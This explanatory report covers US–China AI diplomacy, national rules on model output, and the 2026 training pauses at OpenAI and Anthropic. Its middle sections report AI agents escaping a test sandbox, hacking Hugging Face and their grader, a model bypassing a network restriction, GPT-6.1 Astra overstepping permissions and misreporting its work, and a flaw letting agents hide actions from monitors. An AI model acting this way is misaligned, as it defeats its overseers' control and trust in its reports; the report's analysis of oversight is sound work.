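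Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects American hostility to increase China's influence within international organisations but perhaps reduce the organisations' own influence. Both countries are also building their own groups. China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine Pax Silica partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting those supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they will work together against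 the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed groups and said AI should benefit all humanity, a universal principle that also suits China's interests because China is the country most obviously excluded from Pax Silica.

### What governments let models say

Disagreement about values is most concrete in national rules on what AI models may generate. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include democracy, freedom and the rule of law, as well as patriotism and harmony. In more practical terms, the rule forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

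A 2024 technical standard turned this into a test. A developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The developer also prepares at least 500 acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The second requirement stops a developer from passing by making the model avoid politics altogether, so the model has to discuss the political system in a way the authorities accept.

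President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's replacement. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

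Neutrality is hard to define, and the order's example is not neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that includes the ideas of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether hiring managers have unconscious biases is partly an empirical question, so a model that reports the evidence for them could satisfy the truth-seeking principle, yet the official who wrote the contract might still object.

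The two sets of rules differ most in reach. The US rules cover only the models that the government buys, so Americans can use others, while China's rule covers every such service offered to the public. A developer can sell the US government a different version from the one it sells to everyone else, but the government is a large customer, and a company may not bother to maintain a separate model for it.

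### Do models from different countries have different values?

Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked 17 models about 4,339 political figures, in English and in Chinese. Each model first described a person, without being asked for an opinion, and then rated how favourable its own description was. This method avoids direct questions about a model's politics, which often produce refusals or stock answers.

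Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model also judged people differently in the two languages, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the training text. The Western models differed among themselves on subjects such as inclusion and inequality. So there was no single set of Western values in the models to compare with a Chinese one, and no obviously neutral model to use as a baseline for measuring bias in the others.

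In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32 percent, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models were also more restrictive when questioned in English, which suggests deliberate tuning as well as censored training text.

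Pan and Xu chose the subject on which Chinese law is strictest, so they measured the gap where it is widest. The models would probably give similar answers to most questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to fix a boiler. Both studies also used models that have since been replaced. Still, the studies show why access to AI involves values even when nobody mentions ethics. A school in Nairobi that builds a history tutor on a foreign model also takes on some of the judgements about history built into that model, though it can try to change them if the model is open-weight.

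### Universal rights, Western power and a shared minimum

Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone can write rules for the whole world long before AI. Human-rights universalists think that people have some protections simply because they are people. James Griffin, in *On Human Rights* (2008), bases these protections on our capacity to form a picture of a good life and pursue it. On this view, mass surveillance is wrong because people who know the state is watching stop reading, saying and joining what they otherwise would, and this harm is the same whatever their nationality. A government's disagreement does not refute the argument, a point Amartya Sen also made about democracy.

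Critics answer that powerful countries have usually decided what counts as universal. The UN had only 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. The legal scholar Makau Mutua argues in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001) that human rights campaigns cast non-Western states as savages, their people as victims and the West as the rescuer. Critics could say the same of AI, because a country with most of the leading laboratories can describe its own safety standard as protection for humanity, then use that standard to decide which foreigners get the technology.

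The historical part of this charge is only partly right. The declaration's drafters included Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Sen has also asked whom governments speak for when they reject rights as Western, since the people they imprison may disagree. And people who complain that a powerful state applies a rule selectively usually think the rule is good. Someone who objects that Washington protects Americans from surveillance but not Kenyans wants the protection to be more universal. Mutua's criticism is therefore a strong reason to distrust a single country as the judge, but a weaker reason to abandon common rules.

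A middle view is that people can agree on a few prohibitions without agreeing on the reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a 1947 UNESCO inquiry into human rights, reported that members of one commission explained their agreement on a list of rights by saying "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". John Rawls later called a similar idea an overlapping consensus. Charles Taylor gave the example of Thai Buddhists who start from non-violence and reach conclusions close to Western human rights. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI.

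People with different values can agree on the wording of a ban on AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen. A universalist supports it because everyone has a right to life, a Confucian because rulers owe their people protection, and a strategist because the disease would reach his own country. They disagree when the wording does not clearly settle a case, such as whether a vaccine laboratory may use the same model, because each then returns to the original reasons, which lead to different answers.

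Governments negotiating a shared minimum also tend to agree on prohibitions that protect governments. All states fear terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, and the chair's statement from China's World AI Conference, as Tsinghua CISS describes it, stresses cooperation against terrorists and criminals. States don't fear their own surveillance agencies in the same way. Because a ban on mass surveillance protects people from the governments that would have to agree to it, it is unlikely to be part of a deal between Washington and Beijing, however widely people would support it.

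### The US–China dialogue and its two names

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI, which covered risks and global governance, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed, but a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026 gave the two governments a chance to restart them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the new executive order on model reviews gave Washington something to offer, but calls the June shutdown of Anthropic's models a setback.

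The former Biden official Chris McGuire wanted the talks to produce safety agreements that would limit China's AI development while placing only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objected that China would have little reason to accept such terms unless it got something in return, such as easier access to chips.

Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September. US officials had already announced plans for a line for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides instead had an understanding, which they described in different words.

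The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Washington therefore announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's 26 September statement called it the China–US AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that doesn't commit China to using it.

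The name could affect what the channel covers. If officials took "superintelligence" literally, the channel would cover nothing yet, because no such system exists. If they used it for AI in general, as the Trump administration does, the channel could include incidents as minor as a faulty chatbot. A useful scope would fall somewhere between the two, but agreeing on a name would not define it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

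Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, explained his aims to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

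By mid-November the alert mechanism that Bessent had discussed with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng was still not working. According to VOA, sources told Reuters that the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. This can work while those officials are in office and on good terms, but an incident may begin when one of them is unreachable or has just left office.

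Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The press accounts describe a leaders' meeting, not a working session of the new dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more specific result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but does not say what they are. Without a text from either government, that report is weak evidence of a new commitment.

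Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. If the agreement holds, it extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to much more of warfare. But its effect depends heavily on what "involved" means. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, so he is involved in every decision even though the machine has in effect made most of them.

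The meeting did not ease the wider rivalry. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad, and Chinese ministries had objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw those curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

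### What an incident notice would need

A hotline needs staff, a rule for when to use it and information to convey. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the US–China AI channel or what would happen after an alert. Past experience with hotlines is also discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

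The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident offers a model. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after radiation set off alarms in Sweden. The convention requires a government to report an accident whose fallout could matter to another country, and to give the time and place, the probable cause, the expected spread and the protective measures it has taken. Both China and the United States are parties.

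An AI notice could follow the same outline. Officials would have to identify the model, say whether it was still running and whether anyone had copied its weights, list the systems it had entered, and advise the other side on how to protect itself. That advice is harder to give than in the nuclear case. Wind data helps people shelter from fallout and is no use for building a reactor, but a description of the software flaw that an escaped model is exploiting helps an attacker as much as a defender and reveals to a rival what the model can do. Officials may therefore be tempted to send a notice too vague to be useful.

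The US and Chinese governments may also have no information to send through a safety channel. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, written for Project Syndicate, that companies do not yet supply the information such a channel would carry. No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the White House Accord sets no deadline for reporting. California's law sets one, but those reports go to a state office. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no single specialised body for AI safety.

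A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system attacks a bank in Shanghai, and investigators trace it to an American laboratory. Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate and an 80 percent chance that the system escaped by accident. It also assumes that Washington would send a false notice of an accident after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. The value of a notice then depends on how often Washington reports real accidents.

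| Share of real accidents that Washington reports | Chance of a deliberate attack, after a notice | Chance of a deliberate attack, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 64% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a notice reassures Beijing considerably. In the second, companies often fail to tell Washington about accidents, so Washington reports them no more often than it would send false notices. Beijing then learns nothing from receiving a notice or from not receiving one. A US law requiring companies to report accidents to the government would improve the hotline more than better communications equipment would.

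In the first row, once Beijing expects a notice, it takes silence as a sign of an attack, and its estimate of the chance of one rises from 20 percent to 64 percent. A government that promises to report accidents should therefore make sure that it will hear about them quickly, or a laboratory's slow paperwork could make an accident look like an attack. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that either may send a query and that the other will answer within a few hours, even if it knows very little.

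### Constraints that an outsider could audit

Law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly want the talks to go beyond warnings. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both countries. In the simple two-state game, that holds without a treaty only if each government thinks a race would be very dangerous and, in some versions, also trusts the other to hold back. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he thinks the danger is lower than Martin and Kelly do.

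In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. If they are right, a government that trusts the audits need not trust its rival's promises or share its values.

The audit also need not be perfect. In the version of the game where racing is tempting, with an accident cost of 0.5, a state gets 3 for keeping an agreement and 3.5 for secretly racing while its rival holds back. If the rival responds to a detected violation by racing too, both get 1. With a probability *p* of being caught, cheating then brings 3.5 − 2.5*p* on average, which is less than 3 once *p* is above 20 percent, so auditors who catch one violation in four would be enough. This assumes that the rival finds out in time to respond. If a few months of secret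 work could produce a decisive lead, being caught afterwards would hardly deter anyone, and the audit would have to be faster and more reliable.

Some constraints are easier to verify than others. An inspector can count chips in a data centre, read the records of a safety test or try to break into the servers that hold a model's weights. Confirming that a laboratory has not run a particular experiment is much harder, because a small one leaves little trace and a better training method may exist only in a researcher's head. An agreement that began with testing and security would be easier to check than a general slowdown, but it would restrain the US and China less.

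Inspections can also expose secrets, because inspectors may have to find out what a data centre is training to confirm that it is not training a forbidden model. Engineers have proposed devices that record only how much computing a cluster does and whether it matches a declared job, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, who include American, Chinese and European researchers, use past cooperation between the two countries to examine what verification could achieve and its limits. They think verification could widen the range of risks on which Beijing and Washington can work together.

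The first audits will probably be the national ones that American companies promised in the White House Accord. But Beijing has little reason to trust an auditor who is paid by an American developer and reports to that developer's board, and American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese company's audit on the same terms.

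## The voluntary slowdowns of 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to slow AI development, but in 2026 two American developers slowed parts of their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and cancelled a planned release, and Anthropic paused some tests and training. Both had found their models getting into computer systems without authorisation. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

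### What stopped, and for how long

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. A large group of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. They had also tried to hack the program that graded them.

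OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

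Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

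During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they had used. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web services use. Its maintainers have since released a fix, so the pause also made some people outside OpenAI safer.

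| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
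| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved with no new date |

### The release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do long tasks with little human help, in October. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch. In internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on these points.

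The fault came partly from an improvement, since GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. A model that works past obstacles may also work past a limit its user has set, because the limit is one of the obstacles. OpenAI withheld the product, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company is looking for the cause of the fault and still refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.

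Few businesses would want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that sold well. A better test came earlier in September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find new flaws and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI released it anyway, with filters against advanced hacking requests.

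### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

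Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument about a pause by one company, but every developer can make it at the same time, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR warned in TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition also fails in a close race, when people need it most. Every developer then has a reason to cut corners, but none has a significant lead, so Anthropic would have no commitment to stop.

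Anthropic still paused some work six months after the promise ended, but a promise made in advance helps others in a way that a pause decided on the day does not. A competitor that knows Anthropic will stop at a certain point can stop there too without losing ground to it. Competitors learned of Anthropic's August pause only after it had begun, and it covered some training environments, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model.

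### Amodei's plan to slow everyone down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all the leading developers slow down together to get round the competitive problem. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was his fear that a group of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers. He did not show how he arrived at that estimate.

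Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks it would have done little good then. The models of the time could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

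1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competitors who agree to hold back their products come close to violating antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In the meantime, he wants companies to set standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

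His phrase is also the title of an open letter by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", which the essay links to. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

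Zuckerberg's example supports leaving the decision to each company, but all these executives have a commercial interest in their answers. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. A common speed limit could help them keep their lead, while a company further behind would lose its chance to overtake them. Anthropic had also filed confidential draft papers for a stock market listing, and some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing. These interests don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, but they are a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit.

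The US government could do that, but President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Without the government, the companies have no antitrust protection for the parts of the second step that need it, and the third step has no American negotiator willing to discuss a slower pace.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

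He argues for staying in the race partly because a leading company can improve the others. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade. Zvi thinks the standards Anthropic is spreading are woefully inadequate, and that it could spread them from second place without pushing its competitors to go faster.

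### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei wants to slow AI development without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect American models from theft, and act against unauthorised distillation. An example with invented speeds shows why he needs these measures as well as a slower pace.

If American laboratories are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimates for one Chinese model, and slow to half speed while Chinese laboratories keep their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the gap closes after 32 months, in which they make 24 months' worth of progress, so they again gain eight months. The time a leader gains by slowing down before its rival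 catches up is equal to its original lead, regardless of how much it slows.

Eight months is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. But if export controls and better security also held the Chinese laboratories to three-quarters of their present speed while the Americans worked at half speed, the gap would last 32 months and the Americans would gain 16. The calculation probably understates the gain somewhat, because laboratories that learn from the leader's published work and distil its models would slow down when the leader does.

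China has an obvious objection to a plan under which it slows down and stays behind. Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude it from global governance. This is a strong objection to the third step, because Amodei wants Chinese cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing would have to accept checks on its laboratories without getting the chips it wants. He could reply that controls are the only protection if China refuses to cooperate or cheats. That is a good reason to keep the controls during negotiations, but it doesn't give China a reason to sign.

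American critics also question why the lead matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. And if AI becomes so powerful that these no longer count, he sees little reason to assume the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the winner of a race might lose control of what it had built.

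### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Pauses would have to last nearly 15 times as long to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for, even if they stopped all progress. Some progress continued during OpenAI's pauses, because the August pause covered only part of its training, and in September its engineers were learning how agents escape.

The pauses did not stop OpenAI from selling or launching models. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) describes the company's releases as coming "at breakneck speed". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, within a week of restarting its largest training run. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed in the week after 20 September, while training of its most capable models was halted.

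OpenAI's revenue apparently kept rising as well. The Business Times reported an annual rate of over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. The Axios figure comes from unnamed sources, so the size of the rise is uncertain. That figure also reflects earlier products, while the cost of a training pause appears months later, when the next model arrives late. Giving up GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more than a pause, since it had already paid to develop the model.

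Rival companies did not stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The launches show that a pause by one company slows that company without slowing frontier AI development as a whole. They do not show that competitors exploited the pause, because companies prepare a release for months and OpenAI disclosed the September incident only on the 25th, after Opus 5.5 was out. In November, after OpenAI had resumed training, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

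The eleven-day pause was probably too short to lose OpenAI any customers, which may be why the company could accept it. Anthropic's competitive argument from February concerns pauses of many months. No developer tried one in 2026, so the year's events neither confirm nor refute the argument. They do show that a company can pause long enough to repair its security without visible commercial harm, so a competitor that refuses even a short pause after a serious incident can't easily claim it had no choice.

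### The White House Accord

Trump wanted companies to supervise themselves rather than slow down. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

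The signatories promised four layers of control, which The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- controls during training and deployment that watch for dangerous skills and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
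- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The four layers respond to the summer's failures. The first is meant to prevent agents from hacking systems as OpenAI's did. But none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop new models, or requires it to pause or tell the public after an incident. Trump could therefore sign the Accord in the same month he rejected a slowdown.

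*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. If one company reports that its controls work and another reports that its own don't, the second may just have hired a stricter auditor.

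A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord but secretly ignored it might still be sued for deceiving customers or investors. But the lawsuit would punish the false claim and leave the company to decide whether to add the missing safeguard. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could use the same four layers and add a regulator who sees the auditor's report.

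### Can anyone check a pause from outside?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it trains one. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The company may have wanted to finish its security report first. But it decided what counted as a pause, when the repairs were good enough and when to tell anyone, and it earns money from the models whose training it had stopped.

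Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had some access to OpenAI for a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

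Embedded evaluators could do better because they are there all the time. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves traces in schedules, logs and staff conversations. Someone with an employee's access could see whether the chips had stopped and whether engineers had just renamed a forbidden run, which an outsider cannot learn from the company's blog. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

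Anthropic's arrangement began in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

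Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

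Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He has a point about a full audit, which would cover every training run, test result and incident report. But six people might be able to check whether a few large runs have stopped, which is a much smaller job.

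The comparison with bank examiners has another weakness, which more staff would not fix. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among the conditions for a good evaluator, yet it chooses its own evaluators. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to give evaluators access and letting a public body approve the evaluators, much as Amodei now proposes to make embedded evaluators part of federal law.

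METR has proposed that developers also let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose what they could not see. Prompt publication matters especially for short pauses. If evaluators had taken a month to report on OpenAI's September pause, competitors deciding whether to hold back too would have received confirmation nearly three weeks after training resumed.
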